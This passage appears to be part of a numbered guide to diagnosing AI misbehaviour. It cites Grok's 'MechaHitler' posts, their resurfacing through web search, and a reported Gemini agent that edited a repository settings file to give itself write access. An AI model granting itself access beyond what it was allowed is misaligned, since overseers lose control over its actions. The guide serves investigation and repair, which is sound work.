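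6. **Rebuild the situation with imitation tools and measure how often the action occurs.** Decide in advance what counts as the action and how many runs to make. If a rerun is impossible, as it was for Shambaugh, report the candidates with odds and say what evidence would change them.

7. **Change one candidate at a time, then pairs.** Run removal, insertion and swap tests on each, and then test any two that may interact, such as the added lines and the hostile threads in Grok's input.

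8. **Make the repair and replay the events that triggered the behaviour.** Then check the places that the repair didn't reach. xAI deleted the faulty lines, but the "MechaHitler" posts had become a meme that Grok 4 later found by searching the web. Permissions need checking too. *Scheming in the wild* lists a report of a Gemini agent that edited a settings file in a repository to give itself write access. If nobody reverses such an edit, later runs can use the access even after someone has erased every note the agent kept.
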